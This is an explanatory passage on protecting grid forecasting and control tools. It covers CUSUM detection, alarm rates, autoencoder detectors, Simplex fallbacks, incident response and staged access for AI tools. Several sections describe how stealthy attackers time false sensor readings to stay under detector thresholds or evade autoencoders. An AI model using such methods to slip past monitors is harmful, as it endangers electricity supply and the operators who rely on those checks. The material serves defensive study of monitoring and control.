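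The index also doesn't account for when each reading occurred. An attacker who raises the temperature reading for one evening hour in the month changes the PSI by about 0.00002. The index also can't detect the spread of heat pumps, which changes demand without changing temperatures. The operator needs forecast errors to detect that change.

### Adding up small errors

A test that checks each hour separately can miss a small, persistent error. If the alarm sounds only when a forecast is off by more than 50 MW, every forecast could be 40 MW too low for a year without triggering it. The residual test in state estimation has the same weakness.

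The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, solves this by keeping a running total. If *r*ₜ is the forecast error in hour *t*, the total is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + |*r*ₜ| − *k*)

and the alarm sounds when *S*ₜ is greater than *h*. The allowance *k* is the error the operator accepts each hour, so only the excess counts. The total never goes below zero, which stops a long run of good forecasts from cancelling out a later run of bad ones.

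Suppose for now that *k* = 10 MW, *h* = 50 MW, and the forecasts are otherwise perfect. With a steady error of 20 MW, the total rises by 10 MW each hour. It reaches 50 MW in the fifth hour and 60 MW in the sixth, when the alarm sounds. A steady error of 15 MW doesn't trigger the alarm until the eleventh hour. A steady error of 10 MW never triggers it, because the total stays at zero.

Forecasts always have some error, so *k* has to be larger than the average size of the ordinary errors. If those average 15 MW, setting *k* to 10 MW would let the total climb by about 5 MW an hour and set off the alarm in about half a day, even though nothing was wrong. Raising *k* to 20 MW prevents this but hides more real faults.

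Ordinary errors also mask small attacks, because some of them offset the attack. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution, are too high as often as too low, and average 15 MW in size. An attack that lowers every forecast by 10 MW raises that average only to about 17 MW. Engineers can instead keep two running totals of the signed errors, one to detect forecasts that are too low and one to detect those that are too high. The ordinary errors then mostly cancel, while the attacker's 10 MW accumulates every hour.

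### What a careful attacker can still do

CUSUM limits the damage an attacker can do while staying hidden. In the example without ordinary errors, an attacker who knows *k* and *h* can cause one error of 60 MW, which brings the total to exactly 50, and then errors of 10 MW in every later hour. Over a day, that adds up to 60 + 23 × 10 = 290 megawatt-hours (MWh). If the test instead checked each hour separately and raised an alarm only above 60 MW, the same attacker could cause an error of 60 MW every hour, or 1,440 MWh over the day.

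The attacker can also choose when to use the allowance. After a 60 MW error, five hours of accurate forecasts bring the total back to zero, and the attacker can attack again in the sixth hour. An attack on one peak hour each evening would therefore never trigger the alarm. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) describes this on-off strategy as a way to delay detection by CUSUM and proposes countermeasures.

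The largest hidden error in any one hour is *h* + *k*, so the operator can compare that figure with its reserve. With 30 MW in reserve and *k* at 10 MW, *h* can be at most 20 MW, and a lower *h* means more false alarms. But an attacker who doesn't mind being caught can cause a much larger error in the first hour, and the alarm will come after the shortage.

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) turned this reasoning into a way to compare detectors in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*. They assume that the attacker knows the model, the test and the threshold, and adapts whenever the operator changes them. The detection rate is then zero by definition, so they measure how much damage the attacker can do while hidden and weigh it against the average time between false alarms.

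The experiment used a room-sized water treatment plant, where the attacker reported a tank as less full than it was. The reported level had to be 0.3 metres below the true level to make the tank overflow. When the detector tested each reading on its own, hidden attacks could spill a lot of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were frequent. CUSUM prevented a spill at a setting that gave a false alarm about every 170 minutes. That rate would be hard for an operator with a hundred tanks to manage, and it is based on only eight hours of normal running, or about three alarms.

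In another test, the attacker tried to make the water acidic enough to damage the plant. This took more than five minutes when the defender used the best model of the process, and less than three with two weaker models. None of the models could prevent it indefinitely, but the delay is still useful if somebody can act in the extra time.

Urbina and colleagues also used traffic recorded at a large working water utility and a simulation of grid frequency. CUSUM again did better than tests of single readings, except at settings with extremely frequent false alarms. Models that linked related signals also let an attacker do less undetected than models of one signal at a time. But an attacker who controls all the sensors and actuators can make the reported readings match the model perfectly while the plant does something else.

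An unusual lack of alarms can reveal an attack. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) points out that an attack designed never to raise an alarm also removes the usual false ones. If a check that normally raises ten false alarms a week raises none for a month, someone should find out why.

A cleverer attacker would keep false alarms at their normal rate. According to *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017), such attacks can push a system arbitrarily far from its proper state unless the operator adds other checks. An alarm shows that an error crossed the threshold, but not by how much, so an attacker can make the errors that trigger alarms enormous. Staff should look at the size of each error as well as the number of alarms.

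### Why most alarms are false

A check that runs every minute runs 525,600 times a year, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 526 false alarms a year. If one real event occurs that year and the check catches it, fewer than 1 alarm in 500 is real. Staff who have investigated 300 alarms and found nothing may not look closely at the next one.

Urbina and colleagues therefore prefer to report the average time between false alarms, here about 17 hours. CISA and its partners advise operators to compare how many false alarms they expect with how often real problems occur.

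The same arithmetic makes many published accuracy figures hard to use. ExecutiveGov reports that C2E2, a project by Sandia National Laboratories and the US Department of Energy, achieved 95% accuracy in detecting and locating cyber threats. ExecutiveGov doesn't describe the test or give a false alarm rate. If the tool checked a grid every minute and flagged 5% of normal minutes as threats, it would raise more than 26,000 false alarms a year.

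*Poster* (2026) notes that researchers usually judge industrial detectors on benchmark data sets, using measures such as recall (the share of attacks caught). Attacks are much more common in those data sets than on a working grid. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attack minutes and gives false alarms in 1% of normal ones. If attacks take up a tenth of the minutes in the data set, 91% of the detector's alarms will be real. On a grid that is under attack for one hour in a year, only about 1% of them will be real.

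### Combining and ranking alarms

Requiring two independent checks to agree removes most false alarms. Suppose one check monitors temperatures and another monitors network traffic, and each gives a false alarm in 0.1% of minutes. Both will give a false alarm in the same minute about once in a million minutes, or once every two years. If each independently catches 90% of real events, both will catch 81%. With one real event a year, about 60% of the joint alarms would be real, compared with about 1 in 500 alarms from a single check.

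These figures are the best case. An intruder may show up in network traffic half an hour before any temperature changes, so the operator might count two alarms in the same hour as a match. That would raise false matches to about 30 a year. The checks may also share a cause of error, such as a storm that brings unusual temperatures and broken connections. If a tenth of the first check's false alarms coincide with a false alarm from the second, the operator will get about 53 false matches a year.

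Waiting for a second check to agree also misses attacks that only one check can detect. It is often better to use the second signal to decide which alarms to investigate first. Operators can rank each alarm by how far the suspect reading would move the forecast, how much reserve is available at that hour, and whether other checks agree. If staff have time for two investigations a week, they can cover the top fifth of the 526 alarms. They should keep the rest on record, because an attacker who learns how alarms are ranked will try to stay near the bottom.

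Alarms from elsewhere can also help with ranking. An odd reading at one substation deserves more attention if a neighbouring company has just reported something similar. Sandia National Laboratories' *Protecting the grid with artificial intelligence* describes a system, still in development, in which devices on the same network share data and alerts, which helps staff see whether a problem is local. Different operators would share only results and alerts, to protect proprietary information.

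### Sandia's autoencoder

That system uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its inputs into a smaller set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the originals. Developers train it only on data from normal operation, so they don't need examples of every attack. It learns how the inputs usually relate to one another and rebuilds the data badly when those relations break down. The difference between the original and rebuilt data, called the reconstruction error, is the alarm signal.

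Fragkos, Blakely and colleagues tested the method on an emulated nine-bus grid in *Cyber-Physical Data Fusion & Threat Detection with LSTM-Based Autoencoders in the Grid* (2024). They gave the autoencoder 111 inputs. Some were physical measurements (frequency, voltage and current), and the others described the communications network, such as how long messages took and how many had to be sent again. In the test scenario, a generator and a line failed, and an attacker then flooded a substation's network to block the command that would have disconnected some customers and steadied the grid.

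The autoencoder, which combined network and physical data, separated normal from abnormal data with 100% accuracy, which implies no false alarms in the test. A version with only network data reached 96.19%, and one with only physical data reached 98%. The test was easy for the combined version, however, because its reconstruction errors were between 5 and 9 on normal data and between 30 and 50 on abnormal data. Results from such a severe scenario give little evidence of how the method would handle a temperature that is 3 °C too high.

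It is also unclear how much the network data contributed. In a Sandia poster on related tests, Logan Blakely, Fragkos and colleagues describe the plotted results for physical and combined data as "nearly identical". They suspect this is because there were many more physical inputs and they had to stretch the slower network data to match the physical data.

The attacker in the nine-bus test followed a fixed script and did not try to fool the autoencoder. An attacker with a copy of the autoencoder could search for false measurements that keep the reconstruction error below 9, just as attackers search for harmful inputs to a forecaster.

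Sandia has moved on to live data with the solar farm trial that began in 2024. T&D World reports that the grid's physical data arrive 60 times a second but gives no detection or false alarm rates from the farm. The false alarm rate will matter because a detector that judged each reading separately and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would raise more than 5,000 false alarms a day.

### Eleven detectors on a simulator and a real plant

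*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Benjamin Blakely, 2026), a study from the US government's Argonne National Laboratory, shows how much a detector's results can change between simulated and real data. Blakely compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on data recorded at a test facility that circulates liquid sodium. He added the same kinds of artificial disturbance to both and scaled each disturbance to the instrument's normal range.

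He also set the false alarm rate in advance at 0.1%, which is about three false alarms a day with a check every 30 seconds. The table shows the share of altered samples that the best detector in each family flagged, for five of the nine disturbances. The classical family uses older statistical methods, and the neural family consists of an autoencoder and a network that predicts the next readings.

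| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift with gaps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| False oscillation in a flow | 100% | 6% | 34% | 1% |
| Small changes that imitate an operator | 100% | 100% | 1% | 12% |
| Related readings changed together | 100% | 100% | 41% | 2% |
| Earlier readings replayed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

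The neural detectors did badly on the plant, but the figures make them look slightly worse than they are. The figures count samples rather than attacks, so a detector that flags 10% of samples could still alert staff to an attack that lasts for hours. The comparison also takes the best of four classical detectors but the best of only two neural ones. Finally, the plant ran steadily for nearly all of the recording, and Blakely expects neural detectors to do better at plants that often start up, shut down or switch products.

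No single detector is enough, because each detects only faults that affect what it measures. One classical method looks for sudden changes. It does no better than chance when someone shifts a reading by a constant amount, because the differences between successive readings stay the same. It also gives a frozen sensor a lower anomaly score than a healthy one, because a frozen value has no noise. A method that compares each reading with its normal level easily catches a sensor frozen far from that level. A simple alarm on each instrument's normal limits gave no false alarms but caught nothing at the severity tested.

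Every detector missed the replay attack. Replayed readings are real measurements from the wrong time, so their values look normal. Signed timestamps and message numbers are a better defence, as long as the attacker doesn't control the device that signs them.

For the invented operator, the most useful finding is that detectors that did well on the simulator also tended to do well on the plant, although the evidence for this is weak. The operator can therefore use a sandbox to choose a few candidate detectors, but not to predict how many attacks they will catch on the live grid.

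The study used recorded data rather than a live feed, and its attacker did not adapt to the detectors. Benjamin Blakely says that an attacker who could test attacks against a detector would be a stronger threat, and he cites earlier work in which attacks evaded autoencoder detectors. He also set the alarm thresholds on the training data, so the false alarm rate on new data could be higher than 0.1%.

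*Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) found a similar problem in a case study of one industrial detector, where a better model of normal behaviour didn't always make attacks easier to pick out. One change to the model either lowered a score for ranking attacks above normal data from 0.573 to 0.452 or raised it to 0.593, depending on what the researchers used as the normal reference. A detector that ranked attacks better could still have badly set alarms. An operator who installs an improved version should therefore measure its false alarms again.

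### What to record

When an alarm turns out to be real, investigators need to work out whether an attack, a fault or drift caused it. The evidence may be gone by then unless the system saved it at the time.

CISA and its partners give an example of how to monitor a tool that predicts when equipment will need maintenance. A statistical test checks for outliers in the downtime that the tool recommends. If the tool normally recommends four to eight hours, for instance, a recommendation of 60 would stand out. Staff follow the tool on live dashboards, ideally on the screens they already use. An audit trail records the tool's operating data, including its inputs and outputs and the time of each.

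The agencies also want logs to distinguish the AI from human users and other machines. If an agent and an engineer share an account, nobody can later tell which of them changed a setting. They also recommend logging who connects to the AI system and what data leave it, which could help uncover a leak like EchoLeak.

For the demand forecaster, the three histories behind the same 60 MW error would leave different records.

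| Record | Altered reading | Frozen sensor | More heat pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each station's temperature | One at 13 °C, two at 4 °C | One at 13 °C, two at 4 °C | All at 7 °C |
| The suspect reading at the local controller | 4 °C, if the intruder changed it further along | 13 °C | No suspect reading |
| That station's previous few hours | A jump or a steady climb | Exactly the same value each time | Normal small changes |
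| Logins and changes to settings | Perhaps one that matches no planned work | Nothing unusual | Nothing unusual |
| Errors on earlier evenings at 7 °C | Normal | Normal | Growing month by month |

The operator can fill in this table only if it saves the individual readings as well as their mean. It should also save the versions of the model and feature program, the forecast, the schedule that staff chose, and any alarms they dismissed. These records take very little storage for an hourly forecaster. For an agent, the operator should save the full text the agent read, the source of each part, and every action the agent took or tried to take.

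The records can still be misleading. An intruder may repeat one exact value to imitate a stuck thermometer, so a technician should inspect the device before anyone closes the case. An intruder may also edit the logs, so the operator should send them to a separate system that neither the tool nor its administrators can change.

Operators should keep logs for at least as long as the data the model learns from. If an operator retrains on three years of readings but deletes its access logs after 90 days, it may find suspicious readings from a past winter and be unable to check who accessed the system at the time.

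## How does the service keep running when the tool cannot be trusted?

When staff stop trusting the demand forecaster, they still have to decide how much generation to schedule for the evening. According to Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab October 2025* (2025), energy companies and their partners stressed the value of "kill-switches", but switching the forecaster off leaves staff without a forecast. They also need a fallback, a simpler program or manual procedure that can take over.

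### A simple controller behind a complex one

The Simplex architecture, a well-known answer to this problem in machine control, pairs a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers thoroughly understand. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two programs that sort lists. One is fast but too complicated to verify, and the other is slow but proven correct. The computer runs the fast program and checks that its output is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead. Verified software also stops the fast program from adding or deleting items. The list is therefore sorted correctly even when the fast program fails, though it may be a little late.

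Control is harder than sorting, because nobody can always tell whether a command is the right one. Simplex therefore uses a monitor to check whether the simple controller could still recover if the command went ahead. Let *R* be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. The complex controller may continue only if

every state the system could reach by the next check lies in *R*

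and the system stays within its safety limits on the way there.

In an invented example, a water tank is 100 cm deep, and the complex controller can raise the level by up to 2 cm a second. The simple controller only closes the inlet, which takes five seconds, so the water may rise another 10 cm. If the monitor checks once a second, the water may also rise 2 cm between checks, so the monitor has to switch to the simple controller as soon as it finds the level above 88 cm. Switching at 95 cm could be too late to prevent an overflow. Switching at 60 cm would be safe, but it would leave more than a quarter of the tank unused.

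The Boeing 777 applies the same principle. Its normal flight software is complex and gives the best performance, while its secondary controller uses control laws Boeing developed for the 747. Sha explains that the aircraft should stay within the range the secondary controller can handle while the normal one is in use.

### When the switch fails

The monitor and the simple controller must themselves work correctly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects the plant only from faults in the complex controller. Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs on time, and that it works despite every fault the designers planned for.

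Isolation helps protect the backup controller if an intruder compromises the AI tool. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, ran neural networks in one isolated section of a chip and put the monitor, the backup controller and the connections to sensors and motors in another. An intruder who broke into the neural networks' operating system would not automatically control the backup. *S3A* (2012) describes a monitor that also tracks how long the complex controller's tasks take, because malware may change their timing before the machine it controls does anything unusual.

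Software that is isolated from the AI tool can still rely on the same faulty sensor. If the tank's level sensor reads 20 cm too low, the water will overflow before the reading reaches 88 cm, even though the monitor and the simple controller work as designed. Similarly, a fallback for the demand forecaster may produce the same wrong forecast if it uses the same altered temperatures.

### Tests with learned controllers

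In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested Simplex on a path-following robot. The complex controller was a machine-learning model trained to imitate examples. The researchers moved from simplified simulation to realistic simulation and then to a physical robot. They report that the design successfully shielded the learned controller and that it kept the system safe when they introduced faults.

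The check that decides whether to switch took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is less than a tenth of the time between commands. The worst case was almost 150 times the average, so in a system planned around the average, the check could sometimes finish too late. The design can also switch between several simple controllers, for example to recover faster.

Nesti and colleagues tried their design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, and report that the fallback helped prevent faults caused by the learned component. Stopping is an easy fallback for a rover, but a grid operator has to keep supplying electricity while it investigates a forecast.

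Proving in advance that the simple controller is safe can be hard. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks while the system runs. In one case study, the design prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally gave unsafe commands.

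The US Air Force has also let AI fly a real aircraft, the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16. The Air Current reports that engineers kept a safety system from the late 1990s, which monitors over 200 limits, when they prepared the aircraft for machine-learning models. Safety pilots on board could also disengage the AI but did not have to, according to Edwards Air Force Base. The flights are a good example of adding AI without removing older protection, but they give little evidence of how well a pilot would take over in an emergency. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* describes later tests of rules that keep an autonomous agent within limits set by operators, but gives no results.

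### Fallbacks for the demand forecast

Suppose it will be 4 °C across the invented operator's region at 6 pm on Tuesday, so demand will be 1,060 MW. The tool has forecast 1,000 MW because a temperature it used was altered. The table shows what three simple replacements for the tool would forecast.

| Fallback | Forecast | Error | When it does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last good forecast, made when the weather company expected 6 °C | 1,020 MW | 40 MW too low | The weather changes, or the attack started earlier than staff think |
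| Load at the same hour last Tuesday, when it was 9 °C | 960 MW | 100 MW too low | Cold snaps and public holidays |
| Last Tuesday's load, adjusted using a second weather supplier | 1,060 MW | None, if the second supplier is right | Both suppliers rely on the same bad data |

Reusing the last good forecast is best for short interruptions, but a forecast for Tuesday doesn't cover Wednesday. Last week's load is always available and doesn't depend on the weather feed, but it doesn't account for the current weather. Adjusting it by 20 MW per degree corrects for most of the weather's effect, and staff can check the calculation by hand. A 1 °C error in the second supplier's temperature would then put the forecast off by 20 MW.

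Both methods based on last week's load fail if someone has corrupted the load records. The forecaster uses those records too, so an intruder in the historian could affect both the tool and its fallback.

The operator can also keep more generation in reserve. If forecast errors are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation *σ*, a reserve of 2.33*σ* leaves a 1% chance of a shortage in any one hour. If the standard deviation is 20 MW for the tool and 50 MW for the fallback, switching to the fallback raises the required reserve from about 47 MW to about 116 MW. That may be affordable for an evening but expensive for a whole winter. This approach also fails if no more plants are available, and the calculation doesn't account for deliberate errors, which may not follow a normal distribution.

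Some operators run several forecasts at all times. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT (2024), describes one forecast that averages six others, and uses several global weather models and commercial weather forecasts. It publishes the hourly forecasts from all its models and marks which one is in use. A proposed rule change that went through committee in 2020 would require ERCOT staff to explain why they chose a particular model. *Wind and Solar Forecasting Practices at ERCOT* (Mago) describes screens on which staff can select the active wind forecast, a method ERCOT modelled on its load forecasting.

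A fallback that runs every day has a track record, so staff know roughly how much reserve it needs. Averaging several forecasts also reduces the effect of a bad one. If one of six is 60 MW too low, the average is only 10 MW too low. But if all six use the same altered temperatures, the average may be off by the full 60 MW. Khan's *Probabilistic Near Term Uncertainty Risk Assessments* notes that different ERCOT forecasts are tied to specific weather models, which should make them less likely to fail together. An operator choosing a fallback should likewise trace its data to the source.

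### Switching in time and limiting the output

A grid operator can also switch away from a suspect forecast too late. A plant that takes eight hours to start has to start by 10 am to help at 6 pm. Suppose staff become suspicious at 9 am, their next check is at 11 am, and the reserve and quick-starting plants can cover only 47 MW. If they wait for the check and then find that the forecast is 60 MW too low, it will be too late to start the slow plant, and they will be 13 MW short at 6 pm. They should start it at 9 am, before they know whether the forecast is wrong, even though this wastes some fuel if the forecast turns out to be right.

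After 10 am, it is too late to use the slow plant, even with a better forecast. The operator would have to import electricity, pay households to delay their washing and car charging, or disconnect customers.

An output limit reduces the damage before anyone notices a problem. The operator could schedule for no less than 40 MW below the temperature-adjusted fallback. On Tuesday, the fallback gives 1,060 MW, so the operator would schedule for 1,020 MW instead of the tool's 1,000 MW. The remaining 40 MW error is within the normal reserve. If the tool was right, the operator has prepared 20 MW too much.

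Limiting how far a forecast can go above or below a reference could cause the shortage the limit is meant to prevent. Suppose the operator used last week's unadjusted load of 960 MW as the reference and allowed a difference of 40 MW either way. On a cold evening, the limit would then cut a correct forecast of 1,060 MW to 1,000 MW. Because low forecasts cause shortages and high ones mostly cost money, the upper limit should be looser than the lower one.

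### Can a person take over?

A person may have time to question a day-ahead forecast, but not each change made by an AI system that adjusts a battery's output every few seconds. The operator can limit how fast such a system changes the output. If staff need 15 minutes to notice a problem, understand it and take over, and the reserve can absorb 45 MW, the system should not be able to change the battery's output by more than 3 MW a minute. Fifteen minutes may be optimistic, since Cloudflare's engineers took over two hours to be confident of what had caused their outage. For faster equipment, an automatic fallback has to act first, and staff can investigate afterwards.

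People also lose practice when a tool does their work. CISA and its partners warn that staff may lose the manual skills they need when AI fails, and may misread the AI's output. They present no experiments that measure how quickly this happens in a control room, but rare failures give staff little practice. If the forecasting tool fails once a year and ten people share the shifts equally, each will deal with a failure about once every ten years.

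Even a well-practised person is not the simple, verified controller that Simplex calls for. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) includes human pilots among the controllers that a backup system may have to override. In Sha's example, a patient can press a button for more morphine after surgery, and the pump has to be safe even if the patient presses it too often. Likewise, if a tired engineer types in a forecast at 3 am, the grid operator should check it with a method that doesn't depend on the engineer.

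Drills can restore some of the lost practice. Suppose each of the ten people forecasts the next day's demand without the tool four times a year, while the tool still supplies the real schedule. The operator can compare the 40 manual forecasts with metered demand to see how accurate its staff are and how much extra reserve manual forecasting would require. Some drills should use old records of storms and cold snaps, because accuracy on ordinary days is a poor guide to accuracy on the days when the operator most needs a fallback. Even then, staff who know they are in a drill will probably notice a fault sooner than they would on a routine shift.

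A better display could save the forecaster time by showing the reading from each station, the gap between the tool and its fallback, and the time left to start the slow plant. The station readings should come by a route that bypasses the tool, or the screen may repeat the tool's error. CISA and its partners recommend written procedures and training in what to do when an AI's output is invalid. They also argue that involving people in everyday decisions keeps them trained for emergencies. That is a good reason to let staff regularly choose between forecasts instead of watching a tool that is nearly always right.

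### Responding to an incident

If a technician finds that a station's thermometer reads 4 °C while the data historian is recording 13 °C, the operator switches to its fallback forecast, cuts that station's feed to the forecasting tool and stops all retraining. If an intruder may have reached the historian itself, staff should also distrust the other stations' readings.

Staff should copy the logs, the model and its recent inputs before restarting or reinstalling anything, because a restart can erase evidence. This can delay the tool's return to service, but a good fallback lets the operator manage without it while investigators work.

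Next, staff have to find out from the logs when the false readings began. If they began 12 days ago and the operator retrained the model five days ago, the operator should restore the version from before that retraining and remove all 12 days of the station's readings from the training data.

The investigation also has to cover past decisions. Staff can recalculate all 288 hourly forecasts from the twelve days without the false readings. For the hours when the forecast changes most, they can then check what the operator did as a result, such as buying too little electricity or failing to pay households to reduce demand. Those records need correcting too, and anyone else who received the false readings needs a warning.

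CISA and its partners advise operators to include these steps, and how to bypass or replace the AI, in their incident response plans. They also recommend contracts that let the operator disable AI features and require the supplier to disclose signs that its AI can give improper advice. An operator that learns during an emergency that only the supplier can turn off a feature loses time it may need.

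Before reconnecting the forecaster, the operator should confirm that the intruder's way in is closed, that the station's readings match those of an independent thermometer, and that the restored model performs well on trusted records. The conditions for reconnecting the tool should be stricter than those for withdrawing it. For example, the operator might withdraw the tool when its forecast differs from the fallback's by more than 60 MW without a good explanation, and reconnect it only after a week of differences below 30 MW. With a single threshold of 60 MW, a difference that moved between 59 and 61 MW could switch the tool on and off all day. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a system unstable.

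### When many operators share a supplier

A grid operator that runs short can often import electricity from its neighbours. This works less well if the neighbours use the same weather feed or forecasting company, because they may run short in the same hour.

Suppose five neighbouring operators each have forecast errors with a standard deviation of 20 MW. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of √5 × 20, or about 45 MW. If all five make the same error, the standard deviation is 5 × 20, or 100 MW. To keep the chance of a joint shortage at 1%, the operators would then need a shared reserve of about 233 MW instead of 104 MW.

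Two forecasting companies may use the same weather model or cloud service, so buying from both doesn't guarantee independence. CISA and its partners advise operators to ask suppliers where they host their models and whether their products can run without a constant internet connection. Neighbouring operators should also compare their fallbacks, because if five of them plan to call on the same standby plant, only some will get electricity from it.

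### RAND's simulations

Widespread use of AI could also cause problems even if its users don't share a supplier. In *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) studied this with a simplified model of an electricity grid. Some players generate power and others buy it for consumers. Each tries to maximise its own payoff, and all lose out when supply and demand don't match.

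In each round, one randomly chosen player may change its plan. It chooses action *a* with probability

exp(*T* · *u*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*T* · *u*(*a*′))

where *u*(*a*) is the payoff from that action and the sum covers every action the player can consider. A higher *T* makes the best action more likely, but the player still makes an occasional bad choice. Players with AI could consider every possible action, while the others could consider only small changes to their current plan.

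The researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each mix of players. With three AI-enabled generators and three AI-enabled buyers, the grid soon performed close to its best and was fairly stable. With six or more of each, a growing number of runs slipped towards a much worse outcome. When a player with AI made a large mistake, the next player often could not correct it. Players without AI could make only small mistakes, which were easier for others to offset.

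RAND's summary for general readers describes operators without AI as struggling to respond to unexpected moves by those with it. In the paper itself, operators without AI are more useful because they slow the spread of bad decisions. The paper also tested AI that let players act more often, lose contact less often or choose the best action more reliably, and none of these caused the same slip.

The result concerns how freely the players can act, and the model represents AI only as a longer list of options. Before Tapia and colleagues changed anything, every player could consider every action, and many of those runs also ended in the worse outcome. When the researchers restricted all the players to small changes, the grid became stable but performed less well than with a few unrestricted players. This supports limiting how much an automated tool can change at once, though it doesn't show where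 a real operator should set the limit.

Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they built on. Their version also leaves out overloaded lines and failures that spread across a grid, so it can't predict blackouts. It also doesn't cover the failure of a shared supplier. The simulated players changed their plans one at a time, whereas a faulty weather feed could mislead all of its users within the same hour.

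## What evidence should a tool need before it gets more access?

Once the hypothetical operator can withdraw its forecasting tool without losing control of the evening's schedule, it can gradually let the tool do more. Each step risks a little more harm to the service and produces evidence that the previous step could not. CISA and its partners advise operators to begin on equipment built for testing, move to more realistic non-production systems, and test on the live system only after "sufficient" testing elsewhere. They don't define "sufficient", so each operator has to decide what testing is enough for each tool.

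### Five levels of access

| Level | What the forecaster may do | What should stop or reverse progress |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Forecast past days from recorded data | It does worse than the existing method in freezing hours |
| Shadow mode | Read live data and write forecasts to a log | It misses deadlines, or its errors are much larger than in replay |
| Advice | Show forecasts to staff, who set the schedule | Staff accept forecasts that they should have questioned |
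| Limited control | Change the schedule by up to 20 MW without approval | It exceeds the limit, or the fallback fails a drill |
| Wider control | Set the whole schedule within an output limit | Any of the above, or staff can no longer schedule without it |

**Replay** takes little effort, but the operator has to give the tool only the data it would have had at the time. A day-ahead forecaster relies on predicted temperatures, but the archive may hold only measured ones. If the weather company's predictions are typically wrong by 1 °C, a replay with measured temperatures leaves out about 20 MW of error. Even a careful replay can't show how the tool would perform on a feed that has changed since the records ended.

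**Shadow mode** means running the tool on live data while its outputs affect nothing. It reveals late readings, broken connections and forecasts that arrive after staff need them. It also allows a fair comparison with the existing method on the same days, but this takes longer than many project plans allow. Suppose the tool's error at the evening peak is on average 3 MW smaller than the existing method's, and the daily difference has a standard deviation of 15 MW. To have an 80% chance of detecting that advantage with the usual 5% significance test, the operator needs about

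(2.8 × 15 / 3)² = 196 days

if the days are independent. A run of that length starting in April would end in mid-October, probably without a hard frost.

The operator should choose the end date and the pass mark before the run begins. If a test has a 5% chance of passing a tool that is no better than the old one, twenty independent tests have a 64% chance of passing it at least once. Checking the same growing record twenty times carries a lower chance, because the checks are not independent, but it is still well above 5%.

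Shadow mode cannot show how the tool's own actions would change the data. Suppose the existing method forecasts 1,100 MW for a cold evening, the operator makes its usual payments to households, and demand comes in at 1,050 MW. If the shadow tool also forecast 1,100 MW, its score will show a 50 MW error, even though it was right about demand without the payments. If only the shadow tool forecasts 1,100 MW on another evening, the operator makes no payments, and nobody learns how households would have responded to them.

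A winter without incidents in shadow mode is also weak evidence that a tool can withstand attacks, because an attacker gains nothing by corrupting a forecast that nobody uses. For an AI agent, shadow mode tests little more than the first step. If the agent proposes restarting a server and nobody does it, the agent never sees the result, and its later proposals respond to a situation it would not have faced if the restart had happened.

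At the **advice** level, the operator can learn how staff use the tool. The operator can plant false forecasts in drills, kept apart from the real schedule, and count how many of the forecasts staff question. If staff catch 12 out of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The service record at this level understates the tool's mistakes because good staff correct some of them. If the tool makes ten serious errors and staff correct six, only four affect the service. An operator who looks only at that record and then removes the staff should expect all ten to affect it.

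**Limited control** lets the operator measure the effect of the tool's actions. On evenings when forecast demand is high, a program could choose at random whether to pay households to use less power. Suppose demand averages 50 MW lower on 20 evenings with payments than on 20 without, and the standard deviation between similar evenings is 30 MW. The true effect then probably lies between 31 and 69 MW, and the operator can allow for it when retraining the tool. For safety, the operator would run this experiment only on evenings with plenty of reserve, so the result might not hold on the tightest evenings, when households might respond differently.

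Small changes can't show all the effects of large ones. A 20 MW schedule change may not affect prices or what neighbouring operators do, while a 200 MW change might affect both.

Wider control would reveal those effects, but only by exposing the service to them. That would be hard to justify for a day-ahead forecasting tool, because staff have hours to read the forecast and automation saves them only a few minutes. Such a tool could reasonably remain advisory permanently. The case for control is much stronger for a battery controller that has to act every few seconds, and for that reason it needs tighter limits.

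Reducing a tool's access should be easier than expanding it. Any engineer on shift should be able to return the tool to shadow mode immediately, but expanding its access should require a review by people who did not build it.

### A short assurance case

The review can examine an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe and secure for a stated use. Ofgem includes AMLAS, a University of York method for building such arguments about machine learning, among the frameworks it keeps under review. Ofgem also expects the people and equipment around an AI component to contribute much of the overall reliability, because the component's own reliability is hard to determine. For that reason, only one of the four sub-claims below is about the model.

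The fictional operator claims, "Until 30 April, the forecaster may advise control-room staff on the day-ahead schedule for this region, with 47 MW in reserve."

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs:** no single intruder or supplier can lower the forecast by more than 47 MW unnoticed | Signed readings from stations with different owners; a team of attackers moved the forecast by at most 15 MW in 5,000 attempts | One company supplies all the predicted temperatures, and the team did not attack that feed |
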